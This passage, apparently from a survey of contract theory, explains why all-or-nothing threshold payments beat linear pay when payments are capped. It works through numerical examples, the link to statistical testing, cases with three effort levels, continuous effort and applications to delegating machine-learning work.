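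Yin and colleagues prove that, as p approaches zero, the average payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit under any rule that depends only on which answers were correct and never pays less for an additional correct one. This includes a bonus for high accuracy. When the AI is nearly always right, a worker who checks and one who doesn't nearly always have identical records, so it is hard to pay them differently.

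For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the proven minimum cost of these more general rules grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. As the error rate p falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm triples. The theorem therefore does not rule out a nonlinear scheme that is far cheaper than linear pay, though the cost of such a scheme would also grow without limit as p approaches zero.

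The paper's remedy is to change what the principal measures. She replaces some of the AI's answers with wrong ones and pays the worker a bonus for each one he corrects. If she plants a mistake in one answer in ten and the bonus is 8, he again catches 80 per cent of mistakes. The bonuses cost her 0.64 per answer on average, however accurate the AI is. This only works if he cannot pick out the planted mistakes without checking. The new payment is also linear, since he earns a fixed sum for each planted mistake he corrects. Much of the trouble therefore came from paying for overall accuracy.

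### When a linear contract loses nothing

If the only outcomes are failure and success, scored 0 and 1, a linear contract pays nothing for failure and B for success. The threshold contract makes the same payments, so the two perform equally well under a cap. For a principal who wants profit, *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids* (2026) proves that a linear contract can do as well as any other. A payment for failure is in effect a guaranteed sum, so she can subtract it from both payments without changing the agent's choice.

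The proof assumes that failure is worth nothing to the principal. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example where the worse result is worth 1, the better one is worth 3, and the agent can secure the better one at a cost of 4/3. If the principal pays him 4/3 for the better result alone, she keeps 5/3. Under a linear contract he needs a share of two thirds, because he also earns a share of the worse result if he does nothing. She then pays him 2 and keeps 1, the same as if she had paid him nothing. She can avoid this loss by giving him a share only of the value above 1.

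Linear pay can also achieve the greatest possible profit when the agent is indifferent to risk and can afford to buy the whole project. This arrangement, Holmström's rental agreement, is also known as selling the project to the agent. It is a linear contract with a share of 1 and a negative base wage. In the example with idle, moderate and hard work, hard work is worth 6 on average and costs the agent 2, so the principal can charge him 4. He works hard and breaks even on average, while she earns 4, more than the 3.5 from the best contract that never makes him pay. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) proves a version of this for an agent who runs a series of experiments. The principal can secure the whole surplus if she can either pay for effort directly or charge the agent in advance.

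But one time in six, hard work gives only a middling outcome. The agent has then paid 4 for the project and spent 2 on effort, and he gets back 1, a loss that limited liability rules out. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* notes that a salesperson does not usually buy the company. *Buying Opinions* (2022) finds another problem when a principal pays an agent to gather information. If the agent can quit after seeing what he has learned, selling him the project does not in general achieve the best result.

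An advance payment from the agent would also reduce the budget a principal needs under a cap. In the ten-item example, suppose the agent pays her 1.67 in advance and then earns a third of a unit for each correct item. Overall, he gains a third for each correct item above five and loses a third for each one short of five. He earns nothing on average from careless work and 1 from careful work, which just covers his cost. The most she can lose is 1.67, half of the 3.33 she needed before. The threshold contract needs only 1.41 and never requires the agent to pay anything.

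## Threshold payment with two effort levels: why it is optimal

In the example with ten test items, a principal who pays 1.41 for seven or more correct items gets the agent to work carefully. No payment rule could do so with a smaller budget. This follows from a theorem by Saig and colleagues for an agent who chooses between two actions. When a budget caps the payment, the best contract pays either the whole budget or nothing, and a short formula gives the smallest budget that works.

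### Which outcomes to pay for

Call the two actions high and low effort, and let c be the extra cost of high effort. The agent chooses high effort if it raises his average pay by at least c:

Σ [f(j | high) − f(j | low)] × t(j) ≥ c.

Each outcome's contribution to the incentive is its payment times the difference between its probability under high effort and its probability under low effort. A careful agent gets exactly eight items right 30.2 per cent of the time, and a careless one 4.4 per cent. Each unit of money the principal promises for a score of eight therefore adds 0.258 to the incentive. Careless agents score six more often than careful ones (20.5 per cent against 8.8), so each unit she promises for a six reduces the incentive by 0.117.

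A cap of B on the largest payment applies to each outcome separately. If the principal promises B for a score of eight, she can still promise B for a score of nine, because only one of the two can happen. The incentive for high effort is strongest when she pays B for every outcome that is more likely under high effort than under low effort, and nothing for every outcome that is less likely. If an outcome is equally likely under both, its payment doesn't affect the incentive.

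The incentive is then B times the sum of the positive differences. Statisticians call this sum the total variation distance, written D here. It is also the largest difference in probability that the two actions give to any set of outcomes. If B × D is less than c, no contract within the budget secures high effort. If it is at least c, this contract does. The smallest sufficient budget is therefore

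B = c / D.

In the example, the differences are positive for scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10, at 0.084, 0.258, 0.259 and 0.106. They add up to D = 0.707, and 1/D is 1.41. If the two distributions never overlapped, D would be 1 and the principal would need a budget of c, the same as if she could observe the agent's effort. No budget would be enough if the distributions were identical, because D would be 0.

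The principal still pays for the same outcomes if the agent is risk-averse. Suppose he values a payment of t at √t. It is still optimal to pay him the whole budget B for scores of seven or more and nothing otherwise, but √B × 0.707 must now be at least 1, so the budget must be at least 2. The argument assumes that the agent has only one alternative to high effort, and it can fail when he has three or more actions.

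### Where the bar goes

The rewarded outcomes need not be adjacent in general, but they are if the problem has the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP), which means that the ratio f(j | high) / f(j | low) rises with the outcome j. The probabilities under each action add up to 1, so the ratio cannot always be above 1 or always below 1. Since it rises with j, it must start below 1, cross it once and end above it. The principal then pays B for every outcome from the crossing point upwards, which is a threshold contract.

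In the ten-item example, a correct answer is 1.6 times as likely from a careful agent as from a careless one, and a wrong answer is 0.4 times as likely. Each additional correct answer therefore multiplies the ratio by 4. The ratio is 0.43 at six correct answers and 1.72 at seven, so the threshold is seven. For a test of any length with these success rates, the ratio exceeds 1 when more than about 66 per cent of the answers are correct.

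The table shows what happens if the principal puts the bar elsewhere.

| Bar | Careful agent reaches it | Careless agent reaches it | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.4% | 62.3% | 2.70 |
| 6 | 96.7% | 37.7% | 1.69 |
| 7 | 87.9% | 17.2% | 1.41 |
| 8 | 67.8% | 5.5% | 1.60 |
| 9 | 37.6% | 1.1% | 2.74 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 0.1% | 9.40 |

Raising the threshold from six to seven lowers a careful agent's chance of a bonus by about 9 percentage points and a careless agent's by about 21, so it strengthens the incentive. Raising it from seven to eight lowers the careful agent's chance by 20 points and the careless agent's by only 12, so it weakens the incentive. A threshold that is too high can work as badly as one that is too low. If the principal pays only for a perfect score, hardly any careless agents get the bonus, but few careful agents do either.

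The cost of effort does not affect the threshold. If careful work cost the agent 2 instead of 1, the principal would have to double the bonus but would still pay it for seven or more items. A budget above the minimum gives her some choice of threshold. With an effort cost of 1 and a budget of 2, a threshold of six, seven or eight would work, which is useful if she has slightly misjudged the probabilities.

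### Why a linear contract never needs less

A linear contract also keeps every payment between 0 and B, so the theorem implies that it cannot beat the best all-or-nothing contract. There is also a more direct argument. Paying B/10 for each correct item splits the budget into ten bonuses of B/10, one for reaching a score of one, another for reaching two, and so on up to ten. The linear contract is therefore an equal mixture of ten threshold contracts, and its incentive is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the largest.

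For the same budget, the linear contract's incentive is the average of the incentives from the ten possible bars, so the best threshold contract always gives at least as strong an incentive. In the example, a budget of 1 gives an incentive of 0.001 with the bar at one, because almost everyone gets at least one item right, and 0.707 with the bar at seven. The average over all ten bars is 0.3, so the linear contract needs a budget of 3.33 instead of 1.41. The two contracts need the same budget only if every bar gives the same incentive, which happens when effort changes only the chances of the worst and best outcomes.

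This argument does not use MLRP. It also applies to any rule under which pay never falls as the outcome improves, since the principal can build every such rule from bonuses at different thresholds. With two actions, some single threshold therefore does at least as well as any of these rules.

### The contract as a statistical test

Suppose a statistician must decide from the score alone whether an agent was careful. The statistician's test can err by passing a careless agent (a false positive) or failing a careful one (a false negative).

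Every contract corresponds to such a test. Dividing the payment for an outcome by B gives a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the test passes an agent with that outcome. A linear contract, for instance, becomes a test that passes an agent with six correct items 60 per cent of the time. The incentive from the contract is

B × (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate),

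so the contract secures high effort exactly when the two error rates add up to no more than 1 − c/B. Finding the contract with the smallest budget is therefore the same problem as finding the test with the smallest total error.

| Contract | Passes a careless agent | Fails a careful agent | Total error | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 100% | No budget is enough |
| Linear | 50% | 20% | 70% | 3.33 |
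| Threshold at 7 | 17.2% | 12.1% | 29.3% | 1.41 |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a central result in statistics, identifies the best test. In its usual form, the statistician limits the share of careless agents who pass (false positives) and looks for the test that passes as many careful agents as possible within that limit. The best test passes an agent when the likelihood ratio is above some cut-off, and a stricter limit means a higher cut-off. For example, if she could pass at most 5.5 per cent of careless agents, the pass mark in the ten-item test would be eight.

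Saig and colleagues use a version of the lemma that minimises the sum of the two errors, where the cut-off is 1. This version suits a principal with a capped budget, because an extra percentage point of either error weakens the incentive by the same amount. They show that the equivalence works in both directions, so their theorem about contracts also gives a new proof of the lemma when the number of outcomes is finite.

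If the contract works, the agent is careful, so any failure to reach the threshold is a false negative. With the threshold at seven, the principal withholds the bonus from a careful agent about 12 per cent of the time.

### When the best contract does not reward the top results

MLRP fails when careless work produces outstanding results more often than careful work does. Suppose an investor hires a fund manager who can do research at a cost of 1 or gamble at no cost.

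| Return | With research | With gambling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 50% | −40 points |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | +50 points |
| Spectacular | 20% | 30% | −10 points |

Research makes only a moderate return more likely, so the best contract pays for a moderate return and nothing for a spectacular one. This contract needs a budget of 1/0.5 = 2. A threshold contract that pays for both needs 2.5, because it also rewards lucky gambles. A linear contract needs 6.67 if the three returns count as 0, 1 and 2. A bonus for spectacular returns alone would encourage the manager to gamble.

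However, a contract that pays nothing for the best result may be hard to use. If the manager could hide part of a spectacular return, he would report a moderate one and collect the bonus. He would then earn the bonus 90 per cent of the time if he did research and 50 per cent if he gambled, so the investor would again need a budget of 2.5. She might as well offer the threshold contract and let him report honestly.

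### What a sharper measure is worth

Under a threshold contract, a better measure of effort reduces the budget because it increases D. The table shows this for tests of different lengths, with the same costs and success rates as before.

| Test items | Best bar | Threshold budget | Linear budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.82 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.41 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 14 | 1.17 | 3.33 |
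| 50 | 34 | 1.02 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 67 | 1.001 | 3.33 |

As the principal checks more items, the threshold budget falls towards 1, the agent's cost of careful work. It cannot go lower, because his average pay has to cover that cost. Most of the saving comes from the first few items. If checking an item costs the principal 0.01 and she pays for it from the same fund, she needs 1.51 in total with ten items, 1.37 with twenty and 1.52 with fifty.

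Saig and colleagues found the same pattern with real data on classifiers that recognise handwritten digits. They calculated the budget a client would need to get 85 per cent accuracy from a provider who could choose among many sizes of training set. Longer tests reduced the required budget, but at realistic test lengths it stayed above the cost of the training data.

They also found that two methods with the same training cost can need very different budgets. A neural network and a method based on decision trees both need 23,170 training examples to reach about 94 per cent accuracy, but with each example costing one unit, the decision trees required a budget about 100,000 units larger. At about 74 per cent accuracy, where both methods need 362 examples, the decision trees required about 100 units less. The budget depends on how clearly the test results distinguish training on the intended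 amount of data from training on a cheaper amount. A client who compares methods only by their training costs could therefore choose the wrong one.

A principal can also save on testing by running further tests only when the first result is ambiguous. Suppose she tests ten items, pays the bonus for a score of eight or more and refuses it for five or fewer. If the score is six or seven, she tests ten more items and pays if the total reaches fourteen. She needs a budget of 1.21, compared with 1.41 if she always tests ten items and 1.17 if she always tests twenty. When the agent is careful, the principal tests the extra items only 29 per cent of the time, so she tests about thirteen on average and gets most of the benefit of testing twenty.

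*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies such two-stage evaluation for a user who hires an AI provider and cannot see which model the provider runs. The user wants to keep the average cost of payments and evaluation low and has no cap. In one case study, the cheap first signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one is a comparison with a reference answer, priced at the cost of human judges. Under the best contract, the user buys the comparison only for short answers, and pays $0.47 if a short answer wins and $0.03 for any long answer. The user gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14 per cent more than from the best contract without selective checking.

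A second case study uses software repairs, which the user checks with automatic tests. The best policy is to run extra tests after a perfect first result when they are cheap, after a complete failure when they cost more, and not at all when they are expensive. Of the combinations the researchers tried, three initial tests and seventeen further ones gave the lowest cost.

The cost of evaluation can also cancel out the gain from good work. In an example from the same paper, good work is worth 2 to the user and costs the provider 1, but the first signal reveals nothing and a conclusive inspection costs another 1. The user can get good work only by paying for both the work and the inspection, which leaves her with nothing. If she can commit to inspecting at random, she could inspect one time in a hundred and multiply the payment by a hundred. This would preserve the incentive and nearly eliminate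 the inspection cost. But the largest payment grows without limit as inspections become rarer, so a principal with a capped budget can use this method only to a small extent.

### Risk, average cost and data collected over time

Two payment levels also work well when a principal with plenty of data wants to minimise the average pay of an agent who dislikes risk. In *Monitoring with Rich Data*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) compare contracts by how quickly the cost of securing an action approaches what it would be if the principal could watch the agent. With two wage levels, the excess cost shrinks exponentially with the number of signals, n, and no other contract has a faster exponential rate. With linear pay, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

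In a numerical example, each signal averages 0 under low effort and 1 under high effort, with a standard deviation of 1. The principal would pay 16.1 if she could watch the agent. With twenty signals, the best linear contract costs her about 0.65 more than that, and the best two-level contract at most 0.004 more.

The best bar in this setting is more lenient than under a cap. Frick and colleagues find that it should be only slightly above a careless agent's average score. With many signals, nearly all careless agents fail even a lenient bar, so the main remaining cost comes from careful agents who fail by bad luck. An agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for that risk, which a lower bar reduces. In their example, a bar at 0.1 brings the cost down much faster than a bar at 0.5, halfway between the two averages.

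These results assume that the agent chooses from a finite list of actions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead lets effort vary continuously in a model of people who label data for language models. It finds that linear contracts then approach the ideal at the best possible rate, while two-level contracts do not.

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-action problem to systems that change over time. The agent picks one of two ways to control the system, and the principal sees a series of noisy measurements. The paper assumes that contracts have two payment levels, whereas under a cap the two levels follow from the theorem. It shows that the principal should choose between the payments with a likelihood-ratio test on the whole series. If she cannot fine the agent, she pays nothing for a failed test. The bonus for a pass is again the extra cost of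 effort divided by how much that effort raises the chance of passing, with adjustments for delay and the agent's dislike of risk.

A longer series of measurements separates high from low effort more clearly, but the agent has to wait longer for his money, and the model assumes that he is less patient than the principal. Jeong and colleagues simulate a health insurer that weighs a customer every week and wants her to walk about 7,150 steps a day instead of 4,550. The insurer's cost is lowest if it waits 80 weeks and then pays a bonus of $217. For a power station that has to keep the grid frequency steady, where measurements arrive ten times a second, the best measurement period is 1.8 seconds.

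## More than two effort levels: when the threshold survives and when it fails

Most agents have more than two ways to do a job. A provider who trains a classifier can buy any number of training examples. Under a given contract, he may prefer buying 10,000 to buying none, but prefer buying 5,000 to either. To implement an action, the principal has to deter every cheaper one. *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems* notes that it is generally hard to tell which alternatives will constrain the contract. A threshold that deters idleness at low cost may do little to deter partial effort, so the best contract sometimes includes a partial payment.

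### A middle action in the ten-item example

Suppose the agent who faces ten test items can also do passable work, at a cost of 0.45, and get each item right with probability 0.65. Saig and colleagues use these numbers to show that MLRP does not guarantee a threshold payment with three actions.

| Work | Cost | Exactly 7 right | 7 or more | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0 | 11.7% | 17.2% | 5.5% |
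| Passable | 0.45 | 25.2% | 51.4% | 26.2% |
| Careful | 1 | 20.1% | 87.9% | 67.8% |

When the agent could only be careful or careless, the best contract paid 1.41 for seven or more correct items. Under that contract, careful and careless work each leave him with 0.24 after his costs, but passable work leaves him with 0.28, so he does passable work.

If the principal keeps the threshold at seven, careful work raises the agent's chance of the bonus by 36.5 percentage points over passable work and costs him 0.55 more. She therefore needs a budget of 0.55/0.365, or 1.51. With a threshold of eight, a budget of 1.32 would deter passable work, but she would need 1.60 to deter carelessness. The best threshold is still seven.

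The difficulty lies in the score of seven. It is more likely after careful work than after careless work, so paying for it discourages carelessness. But it is more likely still after passable work, so paying for it also makes passable work more attractive. The principal can compromise by paying part of the budget for a seven. If she pays x for a seven and B for eight or more, the agent is indifferent between careful work and each alternative when

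0.416B − 0.051x = 0.55 (against passable work)

0.623B + 0.084x = 1 (against careless work).

The solution is x = 1.10 and B = 1.46. With a budget of 1.48, she can get careful work with this contract but at best passable work with a threshold payment.

### Why the best contract is still nearly a threshold

No contract can secure careful work for less than 1.46. An agent could choose randomly between passable work, with probability 62 per cent, and careless work. If he prefers careful work to each of these, he also prefers it to the mixture, so the contract must deter the mixture too. Because the mixture is a single alternative, the formula for two actions applies. The mixture costs him 0.72 less than careful work on average, and its total variation distance from careful work is 0.494. Dividing 0.72 by 0.494 gives 1.46.

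This reasoning also limits how far the best contract can depart from a threshold. Linear programming duality implies that some mixture of the lower-effort actions is as hard to deter as all of them together. MLRP also holds between the target action and any such mixture, so the principal pays in full above some outcome and nothing below it. Only an outcome that is exactly as likely under the target action as under the mixture can earn a partial payment, and there is at most one such outcome if the likelihood ratio always rises. In the example, it is the score of seven, which has a probability of 20.1 per cent under both.

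A risk-neutral agent would be indifferent between the partial payment and a threshold that the principal picks at random, setting it at seven about three times in four and at eight otherwise. The partial payment matters less on a finer scale of outcomes, since it applies to a single score. On a continuous scale, where each individual outcome has zero probability, a threshold is optimal again.

### A three-outcome example by hand

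Saig and colleagues also give a smaller example, with three actions and three outcomes. It satisfies MLRP too.

| Effort | Cost | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Medium | 0.45 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| High | 1 | 10% | 35% | 55% |

A poor outcome is less likely under high effort than under either alternative, so the principal pays nothing for it. Let x be the payment for a fair outcome and B the payment for a good one. The agent prefers high effort if

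0.25B − 0.05x ≥ 0.55 (against medium effort)

0.35B + 0.05x ≥ 1 (against low effort).

Adding the two conditions cancels x and leaves 0.6B ≥ 1.55, so the budget B must be at least 2.58. A budget of 2.58 is enough if she pays 1.92 for a fair outcome.

*Delegated Classification* does not include a linear contract in this example, but its numbers can be used to compare one. If the three outcomes count as 0, 1 and 2, a linear contract pays B/2 for a fair outcome and B for a good one. The table shows the budget each contract needs against each alternative. For each contract, the principal needs the larger of the two budgets.

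| Contract | Against medium effort | Against low effort | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment for fair or good | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Full payment for good only | 2.20 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Linear | 2.44 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Best contract | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

The linear contract needs a smaller budget than either threshold contract. This could not happen with two actions, because a linear contract is an average of threshold contracts and so cannot beat the best of them. With three actions, the best threshold depends on which alternative the principal wants to deter. A low threshold is poor at deterring medium effort and a high one is poor at deterring low effort, but an average of the two deters both fairly well.

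The result depends a lot on the coarse scale. With only three outcomes, the linear contract differs from the best one only in paying 50 per cent of the budget for a fair outcome instead of 74 per cent. On the ten-item test, the linear contract spreads the budget over ten bars, most of which hardly affect the agent's choice. It needs a budget of 3.67 to secure careful work when passable work is available, compared with 1.51 for the best threshold.

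### A condition that restores the threshold

A threshold is guaranteed to be optimal under a condition that Saig and colleagues call concave MLRP, which combines MLRP with diminishing returns to effort. The bar is set at the lowest outcome that is at least as likely under the target action as under the next-cheapest action. The chance of reaching this bar must rise with the cost of the action at a diminishing rate.

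To see why this is enough, let a be the target action, b the next-cheapest action and s(a) the chance that action a reaches the bar. The smallest budget that deters b is

B = [c(a) − c(b)] / [s(a) − s(b)].

Now consider any cheaper action d. With diminishing returns, the whole climb from d to a must raise the chance of success by at least as much per unit of cost as the last step from b to a does:

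[s(a) − s(d)] / [c(a) − c(d)] ≥ [s(a) − s(b)] / [c(a) − c(b)] = 1/B.

Rearranging gives B × [s(a) − s(d)] ≥ c(a) − c(d), so the bonus also deters d. The principal can therefore design the contract as if b were the only alternative. No contract with a smaller budget would work, because it could not deter b.

In the ten-item example, the condition sets the threshold at eight. Moving from careless to passable work raises the chance of reaching eight by 46 percentage points per unit of cost, and moving from passable to careful work raises it by 76. The condition fails because these returns increase. It would hold if passable work cost 0.33 or less, as the next table shows.

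| Cost of passable work | Best payment for 7 | Best payment for 8 or more | Budget for the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| 0.45 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1.51 |
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

When passable work has a low effort cost, it is the agent's main temptation, and a contract that deters it also deters carelessness. When that cost is above about 0.48, passable work is unattractive to the agent, and the contract designed to deter carelessness also deters passable work. A threshold is then optimal even though the condition fails, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The principal benefits from a partial payment only when the effort cost is between about 0.33 and 0.48, and even there a threshold requires at most about 7 per cent more budget.

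The condition is more plausible for some jobs than for others. A common model of classifiers assumes that the error rate shrinks as a power of the number of training examples. Saig and colleagues prove that the condition holds in this model if the smallest training set the provider can choose is large enough. For a curve fitted to a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, with 30 test items, returns diminish beyond about 2,000 training examples. Below that number, the classifier is so far from the bar that more data at first has little effect on its chance of passing.

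### Testing one alternative at a time

The principal can try a simple method before doing the full calculation. She picks an action that takes less effort than the target action, works out the best contract as if it were the agent's only alternative, and checks whether he would choose the target action under that contract. If he would, the contract is optimal, because any contract that gets him to choose the target action must deter that alternative, and none can do so with a smaller budget. If not, she tries the next alternative. Saig and colleagues call this the single binding action algorithm.

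In the ten-item example with passable work at 0.45, the method fails. The contract designed against passable work pays 1.32 for eight or more, and the agent responds by being careless. The contract designed against carelessness pays 1.41 for seven or more, and the agent does passable work instead. The principal then has to solve a linear program to find the smallest B that satisfies all the conditions at once. This is routine, but in the researchers' tests it took about a tenth of a second, roughly a thousand times as long as the simple method.

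Requiring all-or-nothing payments can make the best contract much harder to find. A test with 100 items has 101 possible scores, and the principal could choose among more than 10³⁰ sets of scores to reward. Saig and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must set variables to true or false so that every clause on a list is satisfied. They turn each variable into an outcome that the principal may or may not reward, and each clause into a lower-effort action that she must deter. A fast way to find the best all-or-nothing contract would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. Threshold contracts avoid this difficulty because the principal has only about a hundred thresholds to compare on a 100-item test.

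To find out how often a threshold is good enough, the researchers used records of how eight machine-learning methods get better at recognising handwritten digits with more data. The provider could choose training sets of 16 to 32,768 examples, and the client tested each classifier on ten items. The paper reports that thresholds were optimal in 92.6 per cent of cases and that the simple algorithm succeeded in 87.4 per cent. Where a threshold contract could implement the target, the best one needed only 0.26 per cent more budget on average than the best contract of any kind.

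A threshold was optimal in every case for a method that classifies each data point by its nearest neighbours, but in only 82 per cent of cases for one based on decision trees. For the perceptron, a simple early type of neural network, MLRP held in only 69 per cent of cases, yet a threshold was optimal in 94 per cent. These figures come from one task, in which the cost of effort is proportional to the amount of data. They are weaker evidence about jobs in which quality improves in sudden jumps.

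### Effort on a continuous scale

An agent can often adjust his effort by any amount. Suppose output equals his effort e plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ, and the principal pays B if output reaches a bar q. A little more effort makes a difference only if output would otherwise have fallen just short of the bar. The incentive to add a unit of effort is therefore the bonus times the density of the noise at the bar,

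B × φ((q − e)/σ) / σ,

where φ is the standard bell curve. The curve is highest at zero, so the incentive is strongest when the bar equals expected output. It is then about 0.4B/σ.

*Moral hazard with bounded payments* gives a more general formula. At each level of output, it multiplies the slope of pay by how much extra effort reduces the chance of falling below that level, then adds up the results. A linear contract spreads the rise in pay over the whole range of output, while a threshold contract concentrates it at one point. To encourage a little more effort, the best place for the threshold is where that effort most reduces the chance of falling short. With normal noise, this is expected output.

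Suppose σ is 1 and effort e costs the agent e²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is e. If the principal wants an effort of 2, she can set the bar at 2 and pay 5.01 for reaching it. The agent then reaches the bar half the time and earns 2.51 on average, or 0.51 after the cost of his effort. With no effort, he would reach the bar 2.3 per cent of the time and earn 0.11 on average, so he prefers to work.

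If she wants an effort of 3, the same calculation gives a bar of 3 and a bonus of 7.52. At that effort, he would gain nothing from working slightly more or less. But he would earn 3.76 on average and his effort would cost him 4.5, a loss of 0.74. He does better by making almost no effort, which still leaves a small chance of the bonus, worth about 0.01.

The principal can solve this by making the bar easier to reach and the bonus slightly larger. With a bar of 2.75 and a bonus of 7.76, an agent who supplies an effort of 3 collects the bonus 60 per cent of the time and is left with 0.15, compared with about 0.03 if he gives up. The principal needs only 3 per cent more budget for this. Under a linear contract that rises from nothing at an output of 0 to the full budget at 6, the agent would have no reason to give up, because each increase in effort up to 3 leaves him better off. But that contract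 would need a budget of about 18.

### The first-order approach

An economist who checked only small changes in effort would have approved the contract with the bar at 3. This shortcut is called the first-order approach, and Mirrlees showed that it is not always valid. It finds an effort level where the agent's payoff is flat, but the payoff may be higher at another effort level further away. Azevedo and Wolff (2025) recount in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* that Holmström used the approach in 1979 and left its validity open.

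Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, identified two conditions that together make the first-order approach valid: MLRP and convexity of the distribution function. Convexity means that the chance of reaching any given output rises with effort at a diminishing rate. This condition resembles the one used by Saig and colleagues but covers every possible bar instead of one.

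Any contract under which pay never falls with output is a set of bonuses, each paid when output reaches a certain threshold. If effort has diminishing returns on the chance of reaching every threshold, it also has diminishing returns on expected total pay. As long as each extra unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last, the agent's payoff then has a single peak, so an effort level is best for the agent if no small change improves on it.

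Normal noise violates the convexity condition. With the bar at 3 in the example, the chance of reaching it is 0.1 per cent at an effort of zero, 2.3 per cent at 1, 16 per cent at 2 and 50 per cent at 3. Each unit of effort up to 3 raises the chance by more than the one before, so an agent who does not intend to get close to 3 has little reason to exert any effort.

Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called the convexity condition too restrictive and proposed replacements. These are of limited help with thresholds because they depend on a payment schedule that flattens out as output rises, as Conlon pointed out in 2009 (quoted by Azevedo and Wolff). A threshold schedule does not fit this requirement, since it pays nothing at first and then starts to climb.

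Azevedo and Wolff argue that the shortcut is more reliable than this history suggests. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, it is valid for an agent who dislikes risk and can never be made to pay, provided his alternative to the job is good enough. In their main example, output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000. The shortcut fails if the agent would accept a job that leaves him the equivalent of $1,000 worse off, but it works at every positive reservation wage they plot. An agent with poor alternatives gets a harsh contract that pays nothing until output is close to the target, which tempts him to give up. The principal has to pay for lower outputs too in order to attract an agent with better alternatives, and this makes doing the job properly more attractive than giving up.

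This helps a principal with a capped budget only a little. In the basic model the agent has no better offer, and the cap favours a contract that pays nothing below a threshold. The shortcut is most likely to mislead under these conditions, so she should compare the agent's payoff at the intended effort with his payoff from giving up.

The first-order approach can also reject a bonus that works. *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Jiang, 2025) gives an example in which output is effort plus a random amount that is never negative. Effort e again costs e²/2, and the agent takes the job only if his average payoff is at least 1. A bonus of 1.5 for an output of at least 1 makes an effort of exactly 1 his best choice. With less effort he might miss the bonus, and more would gain him nothing because he is already certain to reach the threshold. His payoff peaks at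 a sharp corner instead of a level top, so the first-order approach misses it.

In this example the approach rules out every contract with a bonus for reaching a quota, which makes linear pay look better. The best linear contract gives the agent 73 per cent of output, induces an effort of 0.73 and leaves the principal with 0.46. The bonus induces an effort of 1 and leaves her with 0.5, the most she could get from any contract. Jiang warns that comparisons of commissions and bonuses for sales staff may go wrong in this way. The principal in this example has no cap on payments, but the bonus would also suit a principal who had one, because it never costs more than 1.5. The linear payment has no upper limit because output has none.

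### Agents who can choose any distribution of results

So far the agent has chosen how hard to work, and each level of effort fixed the odds of each result. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) instead lets him choose any odds, at a cost that depends on the odds he chooses. For example, he could make a middling result slightly more likely and a good one slightly less likely without changing anything else. Holmström and Milgrom studied such an agent in 1987, and *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) extends the approach to agents with private information.

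Suppose there are two possible outputs, failure and success, and the agent is indifferent to risk. If a success probability of p costs him p², raising p slightly from 0.5 costs him 1 per unit of probability, so the principal gets p = 0.5 by paying 1 more for success than for failure. Similarly, with more outputs, the payment for each one equals the agent's marginal cost of making that output more likely, plus a constant that is the same for all outputs. If he dislikes risk, this rule applies to the value he places on the payment.

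This rule does not depend on the likelihood ratio. In the standard model, the principal rewards a result because it is evidence of effort. But when an agent can alter the odds of every result separately, slacking has no fixed pattern that she could infer from the results. Once she has decided which odds she wants, she has only the constant left to choose, and she sets it as low as limited liability allows.

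Pay then rises with output even without MLRP, provided that making higher outputs more likely costs the agent more. If a low output paid more than a higher one, he could shift probability from the higher output to the lower one, which would raise his pay and reduce his cost. He would therefore never produce the higher output. By contrast, the fund manager's best contract could pay nothing for a spectacular return because he had only two options, research or gambling.

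When the agent has this much control, a threshold gives him no reason to aim beyond the bar if higher outputs cost him more, because all outputs above it earn him the same. He produces either exactly the required output or the lowest possible one, which is fine if the principal wants nothing else. Georgiadis and colleagues show that, in one family of cost functions with an agent who is indifferent to risk, a profit-seeking principal wants either a single level of output or a mixture of only the lowest and the highest. She can get the first with a bar at the output she wants, and the second with a bar at the highest output. If she wants output spread over many levels, the payments have to rise with the agent's marginal cost across those levels, and a single bar cannot do this.

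Georgiadis and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may have only limited control over the odds. Their results still hold if the agent can make any small adjustment around the intended odds, but not in most versions of Holmström's model, where he chooses only a level of effort. The provider who trains a classifier is closer to Holmström's agent, because he decides only how much data to buy.

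## How the best contract depends on what is limited

Threshold contracts make good use of a capped budget, but in other well-known contract theory papers the best contract is quite different. It may pay only for the best possible outcome, or it may be a loan, a salary that rises smoothly with results, or a fixed wage with a rare and severe penalty. These results are compatible because the papers assume different limits on what the principal can pay and what the agent can lose.

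### From the largest payment to the average

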